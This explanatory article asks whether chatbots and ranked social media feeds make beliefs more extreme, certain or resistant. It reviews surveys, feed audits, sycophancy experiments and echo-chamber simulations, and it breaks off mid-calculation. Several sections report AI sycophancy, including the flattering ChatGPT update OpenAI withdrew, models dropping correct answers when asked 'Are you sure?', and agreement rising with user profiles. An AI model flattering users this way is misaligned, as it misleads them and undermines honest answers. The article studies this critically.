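# Chatbots, social media feeds and the hardening of beliefs

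## What does it mean for a chatbot or a feed to harden a belief?

A chatbot or social media feed hardens a belief when exposure to it makes the belief more extreme, more certain or more resistant to counterevidence. A feed is the stream of posts that a platform such as Facebook or X shows each user, ordered by time or by a ranking algorithm. A chatbot lets people converse with a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and writes a reply to each message. People now use both to find things out and to test what they already think, and researchers have asked whether either one hardens beliefs.

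More people report that AI makes them surer of their beliefs than report the same of social media, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of surveys across 70 countries. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used conversations with a language model to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. These results are compatible, since the survey respondents looked back on their ordinary use and reported how sure they felt, while the experimenters instructed a model to argue against one particular belief and compared ratings before and after. "Hardening" can mean several things, and we need to distinguish them to see how much the evidence on chatbots conflicts.

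### Extremity, certainty and resistance

Attitude extremity is the distance between a person's position and the midpoint of the scale. If 0 means "strongly oppose" and 100 means "strongly support", answers of 30 and 70 are equally extreme, because both are 20 points from the midpoint. Certainty is how sure the person is of their position. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, describes it as a person's separate assessment of whether their evaluation is correct. Someone can be quite sure that the midpoint, 50, is the right answer. There is no objective measure of certainty, so every figure for it relies on self-reports. Resistance is how little a belief moves when the person meets evidence or arguments against it, so a researcher has to present some to measure it directly.

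People who are more certain of a view are usually more resistant to changing it. Tormala and Petty (2004) found that people who were certain of their view of a new exam policy were more likely to resist an attempt to change it. Bassili (1996) found that the surer people were about a political candidate, the more likely they were to hold a similar attitude ten or more days later. But the link can reverse when people are ambivalent, meaning they see both good and bad in something. In the three experiments in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, raising certainty made one-sided attitudes harder to change but ambivalent ones easier to change. A rise in reported certainty is therefore a reason to expect more resistance, but studies still need to test for resistance directly.

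Certainty can also change while the position stays the same. In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), Tormala and Petty asked participants to argue against a message. Everyone read the same text, but some heard beforehand that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Neither group moved towards the message, but only those who believed they had resisted strong arguments became surer of their original view. A chatbot that fails to talk someone out of a belief might therefore leave that person surer of it, and a study that recorded only positions would miss the change.

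### Two people on a scale

Suppose two people rate a policy at 30 and 70 on the 0 to 100 scale, then spend a month using a chatbot or a feed. The table shows three possible results.

| Outcome | Positions | Distance between them | Average position | Average extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 and 70 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Both move up 10 points | 40 and 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| They move apart | 20 and 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
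| They stay put but grow surer | 30 and 70 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

If both people move up, the medium has persuaded them, and the change is a shift in direction. One has become more extreme and the other less extreme, so their average extremity is unchanged. If they move apart, both beliefs have hardened, and issue polarization (the distance between people or groups in their positions on policy or fact) has grown by 20 points. Their average position is unchanged, so a study that reported only that average would find no effect. If they keep their positions but grow surer, every number in the table matches the starting point, and only a question about certainty or a test with a counterargument would reveal the change.

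Beliefs can also harden without polarization. If two people start at 70 and 80 and both end up at 90, their views have become more extreme but no longer differ.

None of these numbers measures how the two people feel about each other. *Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, 2012) argued for defining polarization by the social distance between partisans rather than the distance between their policy views. Researchers now use the term affective polarization for the gap between warmth towards one's own political side and warmth towards the other. They usually measure it by asking people to rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and subtracting one rating from the other. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reported that this gap grew in American election surveys from about 23 points in 1978 to about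 41 in 2016, mainly because people cooled towards the opposing party. It also pointed to settings in which hostility grew while disagreement over policy shrank. Similarly, a month of reading insults could leave our two people at 30 and 70 but make them like each other less.

### How a ranked feed chooses posts

Facebook first gathers recent posts from the user's friends, groups and followed Pages, leaving out any flagged for breaking its rules. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Other models then predict how the user would respond to each post, for example by commenting, sharing, spending time on it or scrolling past. The system combines the predictions into a relevance score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, with some adjustment for variety. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes these steps, and a longer account from Meta puts the number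 of prediction models at more than 100. A separate system adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, it selects them partly by what the user has recently followed, liked or engaged with.

X released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The scoring rule that X (2026) gives there is short:

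Score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The actions include likes, replies and reposts, as well as blocks, mutes and reports, which carry negative weights. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a mild post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A provocative post with chances of 5%, 3% and 0.2% scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25, so it appears higher. Whether the post is true is not part of the calculation, and the reader's agreement matters only so far as it changes what the reader is likely to do.

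The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that platforms rank by engagement because users' actions give the algorithm feedback on every post, whereas nobody can trace advertising revenue or lasting satisfaction back to one decision about what to show. Each click, like and follow then joins the history that the models use to make their next predictions. This loop is the source of the worry about filter bubbles, in which algorithmic personalization narrows what a person sees.

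An echo chamber is a social setting in which people mostly meet views they already hold and discount outside sources. Someone can build one without an algorithm by following only like-minded people in a purely chronological feed. Such settings matter because the people we interact with can change our opinions. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of how opinions spread, describes results in which extremity and affective polarization rose after people interacted in like-minded groups, while affective polarization fell after interaction in mixed groups.

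### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot composes each reply piece by piece, so it does not need a stock of posts to rank. What it writes depends on how the developer trained the model and on the text it is working from in that conversation.

Developers first train a model to predict text. People then rate or compare its replies, and further training makes the kinds of reply they preferred more likely. Because people often prefer to hear that they are right, this training is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

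In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT with, among other changes, a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. ChatGPT became sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company later judged that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have caused this. It said the new signals had weakened the main one, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

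System instructions are directions that a developer, business or researcher gives a chatbot before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The same model can be instructed to rebut the user, lay out both sides or agree with everything, so an experiment on a chatbot always tests a model with particular instructions.

The user's wording can also affect how readily a chatbot agrees. "Is this vaccine safe?" and "I think this vaccine is dangerous" raise the same issue, but the second gives the model a position to agree with. *SWAY* (2026) reviews experiments that found substantially more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions, and even more when the user wrote in the first person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an older finding that adding "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer.

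Many chatbots also carry over a memory of earlier chats, often as a short profile of the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that a profile matched to the question raised inappropriate agreement in all of them, while a mismatched profile changed it little or lowered it. Earlier conversation had a modest effect. When it revealed the user's persona, with no profile attached, it added between 1.70 and 2.55 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found exceptions. Memory profiles did not make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and earlier context from the user did not affect GPT 5.1.

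Some researchers call an agreeable chatbot an echo chamber. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five models 333 opinionated statements adapted from tweets and found that the models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. Those models are long obsolete. "Sycophancy" is a better word for what they measured, because an echo chamber consists of other people, while a chatbot can flatter one user in private.

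### Pushed or requested, public or private

A chatbot responds to a request, whereas a feed delivers posts to someone who may not have asked for anything in particular. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay draws a similar contrast between search engines, where the search term constrains the results fairly tightly, and feeds, where the platform has almost complete control over what it recommends. A chatbot is closer to a search engine in this respect, though a request can introduce the user's belief into the answer in a way that a few search terms may not.

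Feeds also contain many voices, with names, faces and often an obvious political side, and show how many others approved. Those counts could affect how sure people feel. In one experiment reviewed in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, students who heard that a majority of their peers shared their opinion felt surer of it than students who heard that only a minority did. A chatbot offers one voice and no peers, but it can give a long, orderly answer. The same review finds that people grow surer when their information seems consistent and when they think they have a lot of it, regardless of how much they really have. Feeds and chatbots could therefore both plausibly make people more certain, but in different enough ways that one could easily have a stronger effect on some topics and a weaker effect on others.

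Social media and chatbots also differ in audience. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, describes political expression on social media as a performance before others, shaped by reputation, identity and peer feedback, and chatbot use as mostly one-to-one and directed at a task. Political content appeared in 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets, and users wanted information or help with a text far more often than they wanted to state an opinion. The datasets are not a representative sample of users, but they suggest that a laboratory study in which people debate abortion with a chatbot resembles a small part of ordinary use. A chatbot's reply also does not normally come from a member of the other party, so there is less reason to expect it to stir up hostility between parties, even where it changes people's positions.

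### Harder than what?

A claim that a medium hardens beliefs is incomplete until it says what the medium is being compared with. A comparison with no exposure at all covers the whole experience of using the medium, whereas comparing a chatbot with web search tests only what the chatbot adds to looking something up. An experiment that moves people from a ranked feed to a chronological one isolates the effect of the ranking. It cannot settle whether social media hardens beliefs, because both groups still use social media. Similarly, comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one isolates the effect of agreeableness. Even perfect experiments of both kinds would not show whether chatbots harden beliefs more than feeds do. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to one or the other, on the same topics, and ask them the same questions afterwards.

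In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who had help from a GPT model with its default behavior grew more confident by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third, about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers in a group). This figure means little on its own, since people may grow more confident at any task with practice. It becomes informative when compared with the change in a group who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, and who therefore kept running into examples that contradicted their guesses.

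The same study shows mathematically that a perfectly rational person who receives examples drawn from what their own hypothesis predicts, instead of from the world, becomes more confident without getting closer to the right answer. But greater certainty can also be an improvement. Someone who half believes that smoking causes lung cancer, reads the evidence and becomes sure of it has hardened in every sense defined above, and is better informed. On factual questions, a study can tell the two cases apart by scoring accuracy alongside certainty. On questions of value, such as whether a tax is fair, there is no agreed correct answer to score against, so a rise in certainty is much harder to call good or bad.

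## Do people say that chatbots make them surer than social media does?

Slightly more people say that AI makes them surer of their beliefs than say the same of social media. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* reports results from the seventh round of Global Dialogues, the organization's regular international survey of how people use AI and what they think of it. In that round, 44.5% of users said that AI made them more certain about their important beliefs, and 38.5% said the same of social media. Only 4.8% said that AI made them less certain, compared with 13.9% for social media.

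The Collective Intelligence Project concludes from these answers that AI reinforces beliefs "more powerfully than social media", and it attributes the difference to sycophancy. The figures only weakly support the first claim and barely support the second.

### How large is the difference?

The project also describes AI as nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs. That ratio is 13.9 divided by 4.8, or about 2.9, and applies only to doubt. The equivalent ratio for certainty is 44.5 divided by 38.5, or about 1.16.

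| Reported effect on important beliefs | AI | Social media | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More certain | 44.5% | 38.5% | 6.0 points |
| Less certain | 4.8% | 13.9% | −9.1 points |
| Neither (the remainder) | 50.7% | 47.6% | 3.1 points |

The first two rows together show that 49.3% of people reported that AI had affected their certainty, and slightly more, 52.4%, reported that social media had. But among those who reported an effect, about 90% said that AI had made them surer, compared with about 73% for social media.

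"More powerfully" also suggests bigger changes, but these percentages show only how many people became surer, not how much surer they became. Suppose AI made 445 people in every 1,000 surer by 2 points on a 100-point scale, while social media made 385 surer by 10 points. More people would report greater certainty from AI, but the average gain across all 1,000 would be 0.9 points for AI and 3.9 for social media.

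### Who answered?

The project surveyed what it calls a "semi-representative global sample" of more than 2,000 people in two tracks. In one track, 1,033 people answered open-ended questions about public opinion and AI safeguards on Remesh, a platform for online group discussion. In the other, 1,055 filled in psychological questionnaires on topics such as loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots. The article on the results does not include the wording of the certainty question or identify which track answered it. The project's own paraphrases also differ. In one, AI makes people more certain. In the other, people feel more certain after interacting with AI, which could include people who would have grown surer anyway.

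It is safest to assume that about 1,000 people answered. If two separate random samples of that size had rated AI and social media, the standard error of the difference in certainty would be

√(0.445 × 0.555 / 1,000 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2 to 10 points for the 6-point gap in certainty. The same calculation gives about 7 to 12 points for the gap in doubt. In practice the same people probably rated both. If those who said that AI made them surer also tended to say so of social media, the interval for certainty would be somewhat narrower.

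But the participants were not drawn at random. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page lists as a partner Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, describe the sampling as purposive, meaning that the organizers select people to fill out the sample. Hadfield is on the project's staff, which makes the weaknesses they report more credible. They compared each round with world population figures and found an almost perfect balance of men and women, but a poor match for country, gender and age combined. Rural people were especially scarce.

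Analysts can correct for such mismatches by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise because they depend more heavily on a few respondents. Hadfield and Konya, who count 1,022 respondents (slightly fewer than in either track), estimate that weighting the seventh round by country, gender and age would leave it about as precise as a random sample of 188 people. With 188 people in the formula above, the interval for the certainty gap widens to between −4 and 16 points, which includes zero, while the interval for doubt, about 3 to 15 points, still excludes it. These figures are rough, since weighting would also change the percentages themselves, but they suggest that the finding about doubt is much more robust than the one about certainty.

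### Does flattery explain the answers?

Chatbots flatter people, and flattery could well make some of them surer. The Global Dialogues survey did not test this, because nobody varied how agreeable the chatbots were, but later experiments with flattering chatbots test it directly. To support its explanation, the Collective Intelligence Project cites a correlation between delusional thinking and using AI to validate beliefs that other people had dismissed. This correlation may help explain why some vulnerable people turn to chatbots, but it does little to explain why 44.5% of users feel surer.

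Good information could produce the same answers, since accurate evidence also makes people surer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants moved further towards the AI's position when its message contained more facts, statistics and citations, and when they were checking facts rather than weighing opinions. Factual detail also made some of them more likely to reverse their original position. If a chatbot talks someone out of a false belief, they might later report feeling more certain because they are sure of the new belief, and that correction would count as reinforcement in a survey.

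Respondents to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* often said that they treated AI answers in search as a first pass and checked them elsewhere, especially on health or politics. When the other sources agree with the AI, some of the person's certainty comes from those sources.

The gap in doubt might have more to do with social media than with AI. A feed can put a user's opinion next to an angry rebuttal from a stranger, whereas a chatbot usually presents an opposing view only when the user asks for one. If that explains the gap, the 13.9% for social media could be unusually high, and the 4.8% for chatbots could be typical of reading a newspaper or talking to a friend. We can't tell which figure is unusual without one for newspapers or friends.

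People may also bring different beliefs to the two media. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax rules and reads about abortion on social media, for example, would have good reason to come away surer about taxes and less sure about abortion. Heavy users of one medium may also rarely use the other. The published percentages do not separate these differences from the effect of the medium itself.

Some retellings go further than the project does. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* begins, "The more people talk to AI, the more certain they become." To support that claim, the project would at least have to show that heavier users report more certainty than lighter users, and its article includes no such comparison.

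The survey also found that 77.4% of users want AI systems to offer other viewpoints or corrections when someone is discussing an inaccurate topic, while 37% named "validation and understanding" as a primary benefit of AI. The project treats this contrast as a reason to build more disagreement into chatbots. It may be right, but users' preferences don't show how often chatbots already correct people. The 77.4% figure also applies only to inaccurate topics, and people can want a chatbot to correct their facts without wanting it to challenge their values. Some respondents may also have been thinking of other people. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents preferred less invasive help in a crisis for themselves than for a friend.

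### Can people tell whether their beliefs have changed?

A more basic problem, even with a perfectly representative survey, is that people are often wrong when they say whether something changed their beliefs.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, studied questions about whether an event or a piece of information made people more or less supportive of something. They call this the change format and found nearly 200 examples in American polls from 2017 and 2018. In one, a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely". Most of them probably meant that they supported Moore anyway, not that the allegations had increased their support.

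Graham and Coppock call this response substitution. People use a question about change to express the level of their attitude, meaning where they stand now. The question is also hard to answer honestly, since the effect on a person *i* is

effect = *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)

where *Y*ᵢ(1) is the attitude that the person holds knowing the information, and *Y*ᵢ(0) is the attitude that the same person would hold without it. A change question asks whether this difference is positive, negative or zero. To answer, people have to work out both terms, though they have only ever lived with one. In the case of chatbots, *Y*ᵢ(0) is how certain a user would be today if they had never used one.

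People's memories are a limited guide to how their beliefs have changed, because people tend to recall their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. They can also be mistaken about the conversation itself. In nearly 10% of trials in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, participants misidentified whether the AI agreed with their initial position.

To test for response substitution, Graham and Coppock let a random group of people state their current attitude before answering the change question. If people had been using the change question to express that attitude, they would then have less need to do so. The share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points. The drop was much larger for a list of provisions in the 2017 Republican tax law. In the corrected table in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, 70% of Republicans said the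 list made them more supportive of the law when the change question came first, compared with 30% when they had already stated their level of support. These groups had only 37 and 47 people.

Graham and Coppock then compared people's reports with randomized experiments. They showed the information to one random group and withheld it from another, asked both groups for their current attitudes, and measured the effect as the difference between the group averages. On the tax law, the effects in both parties were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although most Republicans had reported becoming more supportive and most Democrats had reported becoming less supportive.

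Another test used an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator. Among Democrats, 87% said that it made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said that it made no difference. In the experiment, the accusation lowered Republicans' support by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale and barely changed Democrats' support, which was presumably low already. Graham and Coppock made 20 such comparisons, one for each party on each of ten pieces of information. In 12 of them, answers to the change question pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment. Some of the experimental effects were so close to zero that their sign can easily flip by chance, but people often reported large changes in those cases too.

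Graham and Coppock's vaccine example is the closest to the question about AI. After US regulators paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, a poll asked whether the decision made people more or less confident in vaccines. Graham and Coppock point out that people who remained confident could express it only by choosing "more confident". Similarly, some of the 44.5% may have been certain of their important beliefs long before they used a chatbot.

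This error should inflate the figure for social media as well, so it may partly cancel out in the comparison. But people might also use the question to express their opinion of the medium. Someone who trusts chatbots and dislikes social media could answer that chatbots make them surer and social media makes them doubt, whatever has happened to their beliefs. That error would not cancel out, and it could in principle account for the whole gap.

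### Better ways to ask

A simple remedy is to ask people their opinion, then ask the same question again later. Lumley (2022), a statistician, considers this much better than asking people whether their opinion has changed, provided the polling method stays the same. Some recent chatbot studies repeat their questions in this way. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that a conspiracy theory was true, talked to an AI about it, and rated the same statement again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants reported before and after each conversation how much they agreed with a statement and, separately, how confident they were in that opinion.

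Researchers can't collect a "before" rating from people who have already used chatbots for years. For such cases, Graham and Coppock propose the counterfactual format, which asks people for their current attitude, then asks them to imagine that they had never learned the information and answer the same question again. The difference between the two answers is the change that they believe took place. When Graham and Coppock compared this format with their experiments, it got the direction wrong in 3 of 20 comparisons, while the change format got it wrong in 12. The counterfactual format's estimate still differed significantly from the experimental one in 6 of the 20.

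Later tests also found that people report less change in the counterfactual format. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes one done after a new COVID variant emerged. In the change format, 39% of people said they were more concerned about COVID and 16% said they were less concerned, compared with 17% and 8% in the counterfactual format. SurveyMonkey found a similar reduction for political attitudes in work with university researchers, and it considers the smaller figures more accurate. Their size alone would be weak evidence of this, but they fit with Graham and Coppock's randomized comparisons. The ratio of "more" to "less" hardly changed, so in this case the change format exaggerated how many people had changed without distorting the direction much.

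A counterfactual survey could ask people how certain they are of a particular belief, how certain they would be if they had never used a chatbot, and how certain they would be if they had never used social media. The answers would show how much, and in which direction, people believe each medium changed their certainty. They would still be guesses, and harder ones than Graham and Coppock asked for. Their participants mostly had to imagine not knowing a single fact they had just read, whereas a regular user of social media would have to imagine years of life without it.

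## How closed are social media feeds and echo chambers?

Most social media feeds lean towards their users' existing views, but few exclude opposing ones. On Facebook and Twitter, this lean has come mainly from the accounts people follow and the posts they choose to read, while the ranking algorithm has added fairly little. Researchers found this by recording what appeared in feeds rather than relying on anyone's memory.

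In 2001, before Facebook existed, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein feared that the internet would create echo chambers by letting people choose only congenial news and company. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble". He thought that services such as Google Search and Facebook were actively filtering out the other side (Messing, 2023, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*). A third possible cause of closed feeds, besides users' choices and personalization, is the network of accounts a person follows, which may reflect family, work and hometown as much as politics.

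### Choice, network or ranking?

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) measured how three causes made the news that users saw more one-sided. They estimated the network's effect by comparing all the stories shared on Facebook with those shared by a user's friends. They then compared the friends' stories with those that appeared in the user's feed to find the effect of ranking, and the stories in the feed with those the user clicked on to find the effect of the user's choices. Among 10.1 million American users, choices limited exposure to the other side's news more than ranking did.

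Messing, who worked at Facebook at the time, later acknowledged a weakness in this conclusion. Facebook also recommends friends, so an algorithm had helped form what the study counted as the user's network.

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the exercise for the 2020 election with data on 208 million American users. They used a segregation index that runs from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, where they have no sources in common. They reported that segregation was high in the news people could have seen, higher in the news that appeared in their feeds, and highest in the news they engaged with.

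In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to *Science*, Messing disputed that ranking had increased segregation. The result depends on whether sources are counted by website or by page. Suppose a website publishes two articles, and 100 liberals see only one while 100 conservatives see only the other. The segregation index is 0 if we count by website, because both groups saw the same source, but 1 if we count by page, because they saw nothing in common. The problem is serious because sites such as YouTube host material from both extremes. When González-Bailón and colleagues counted by page, segregation was higher overall but barely changed after ranking.

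González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average conceals opposing effects. Ranking increased segregation in news from friends and from Pages (the public profiles of organizations and public figures), but greatly reduced it in news from Groups. It also increased segregation among the users most interested in politics. Both sides can be right, because ranking did not put the typical Facebook user in a filter bubble in 2020 but did make parts of some people's feeds more one-sided.

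The stories available to users were already highly segregated by politics before Facebook ranked them. In Northeastern University's *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, Lazer explains that Pages and Groups are much more segregated than posts from friends. People keep friends they disagree with, but they have no similar reason to follow a Page they dislike. Many more parts of Facebook were exclusively conservative than exclusively liberal. Of the links that Facebook's fact-checkers judged to be misinformation, 97% had a mainly conservative audience.

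These figures are out of date. Since 2020, Facebook has added recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow, so ranking may matter more today.

### Audits with automated accounts

Outside researchers rarely have access to data like Facebook's. Many instead run audits, in which they create automated accounts, control what those accounts do, and record what the platform shows them.

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter, now called X, around the 2022 US midterm elections. Each of the researchers' accounts first followed one Senate candidate, then followed more users every day. Half the accounts followed users whom their existing contacts had retweeted, and half followed users Twitter suggested. Twice a day, the researchers collected the first 50 posts from each account's algorithmic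 feed and the first 50 from its chronological feed, for a total of 90,544 posts across 18 accounts.

Each post's author received a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one moved a feed's average score by 1.54 points. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved it by 0.12, about a thirteenth as much. The algorithm shifted the feeds of all groups slightly to the right. This gave left-leaning accounts a slightly more mixed feed, whereas a filter bubble would have moved their feeds further left.

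A ranking algorithm can make a feed less reliable while hardly changing its political balance. Accounts with right-leaning networks saw at least one false or unsupported election rumor in 28% of sessions on the algorithmic feed, compared with 14% on the chronological feed.

The accounts never liked or replied to anything, so Twitter could personalize their feeds only by whom they followed. A real user's clicks might give the algorithm more influence. But *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021) also found that an account's first few connections strongly affected what it saw, while Twitter's feed showed no strong or consistent political bias. Duskin and colleagues report that Ye, Luceri and Ferrara's audit of X during the 2024 election also found a large effect of the network. All three audits predate the ranking code that X published in January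 2026.

Users shape their networks by removing people as well as adding them. The debate in *Science* about ranking does not cover removal, but *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* tested it in a field experiment. Bots followed randomly chosen users, and each bot appeared to share the user's politics, oppose them or have none. The paper reports that people's blocking of accounts from the other side drives political sorting.

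TikTok is a harder test because its main feed depends much less on whom a user follows. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, ran 323 week-long experiments in New York, Texas and Georgia. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favorable to one party. For the next six days, it watched whatever TikTok recommended. Both Republican and Democratic accounts received more material from their own side than neutral accounts did, so viewing history alone was enough to tilt the feed. The tilt was stronger for Republican accounts, which received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing party than Republican accounts did.

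Ibrahim and colleagues also report that TikTok served partisans an increasing amount of content from their own side over the 27 weeks of the campaign. The researchers created new accounts every week, so this trend does not show individual users' feeds becoming more one-sided. Within a single week, the amount of political content jumped after the first day and then declined, though it stayed above the level for neutral accounts. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about 23% of the distinct videos that TikTok recommended.

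An audit by Whittaker and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations amplified extreme content, while those on Reddit and Gab did not. Such audits share a weakness, which Duskin and colleagues credit Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West with identifying. They use automated accounts that have no tastes, whereas a person can ignore an extreme video and pick another. On Google Search, too, people's choices seem to matter more than what they are shown. Robertson and colleagues (2023) compared the results people saw with the sites they visited, and found that users chose to engage with more partisan news than they were exposed to in their results.

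### Why do reviews disagree?

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don't Reflect Our Media Environment* concludes that very few people end up in either. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues' *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Of the 129 studies they reviewed, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers on social media, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support.

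The disagreement is largely about what to count. A woman might repost only her political allies, but get a third of the posts in her feed from opponents and watch the television news every evening. Three accurate measurements would give different pictures of her. A map of who reposts whom would place her deep inside an echo chamber, a record of her feed would show a lean towards her own side, and a survey of her whole media diet would show a healthy mix.

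Hartmann and colleagues found that results across the literature vary with how studies define and measure echo chambers. Studies that define them by homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, usually analyze records of follows, reposts and replies, and most of them find echo chambers. Studies that define them by content exposure often use surveys that also cover newspapers and television, and they tend to find few. An earlier review by Terren and Borge, covering 55 studies, found the same split between recorded behavior and survey answers. Results can also depend on which network a study analyzes within one platform. One study of Catalan politicians on Twitter found separate communities in their network of relations but not in their retweets.

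Each kind of data also has its own bias. Activity records overrepresent people who post a lot, who tend to be more partisan. Survey respondents may forget what they saw, or exaggerate how often they read the other side because it sounds open-minded. Results also vary by country. Fifty-four of the studies covered the United States, where two hostile parties make sorting unusually easy to find. Studies from Germany, France and the Netherlands found evidence of echo chambers less often. Researchers and journals may also be less inclined to publish a study that finds nothing.

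Very few of the studies measured whether people discount outside sources, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen considers the defining feature of an echo chamber. The 76 supportive studies mostly show that like-minded people cluster together. Clustering could harden beliefs, but it could also result from people with firm beliefs finding one another.

### Echo chambers without personalization

If choices and networks matter this much, echo chambers might form even on a platform that does not personalize anything. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by simulating one. Its 500 users were language models, each with a profile based on a respondent to a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly selected user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Everyone saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they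 followed and five popular posts from strangers.

The users soon sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index:

E–I = (ties to other groups − ties within the group) / all ties

The score averaged −0.84 over five runs, where −1 means that everyone follows only their own group. At −0.84, about 92% of ties stayed within a party. Attention was also very unequal, with the top 10% of users holding 75–80% of all followers.

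Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform, in more extreme versions than a real company would be likely to adopt.

| Change | Main results |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | Attention much more equal; partisan sorting no lower; extreme users gained influence |
| Favor less popular posts | Attention somewhat more equal; no measurable change in sorting |
| Favor posts from the other party | Little change in anything |
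| Favor posts that show empathy and reasoning | Ties across parties rose from about 8% to 13%; extreme users lost influence; attention slightly less equal |
| Hide counts of followers and reposts | Little change in sorting; more following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | Little change in anything |

Larooij and Törnberg's claim that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms is not quite right, since popularity determined half of each feed. But the ranking was not tailored to the user's politics, so it could not have created a filter bubble. Political sorting also remained just as strong when they switched the feeds to chronological order.

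Simulated users may behave differently from real people. A language model given a Republican's profile may reproduce a stereotype and follow other Republicans more consistently than most real Republicans would. This would exaggerate the sorting and make the six changes look less effective than they are. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that their simulated users may be biased and are hard to check against real behavior. They got similar patterns with two other language models, which makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation, but all three could have learned the same bias from similar text.

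The results are best treated as a hypothesis about real platforms. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) likewise treats simulation only as a cheap way to compare possible changes before testing them on people. Researchers whose work the University of Rochester announced in 2026 are more hopeful about redesign. They argue that echo chambers are partly a design choice and that more randomness in feeds could soften them.

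Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, avoids the problem of stereotyped language models by using a simulation without language models. It spreads 2,000 simulated people, each with one of two fixed opinions, at random over 20 communities. Each person meets ten random members of their community and moves to another community, chosen at random, if too few of the ten agree with them. The simulated people are very tolerant of disagreement and never look for allies.

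Suppose people leave when no more than one of the ten agrees. In an evenly mixed community, the probability of this is

P(leave) = (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

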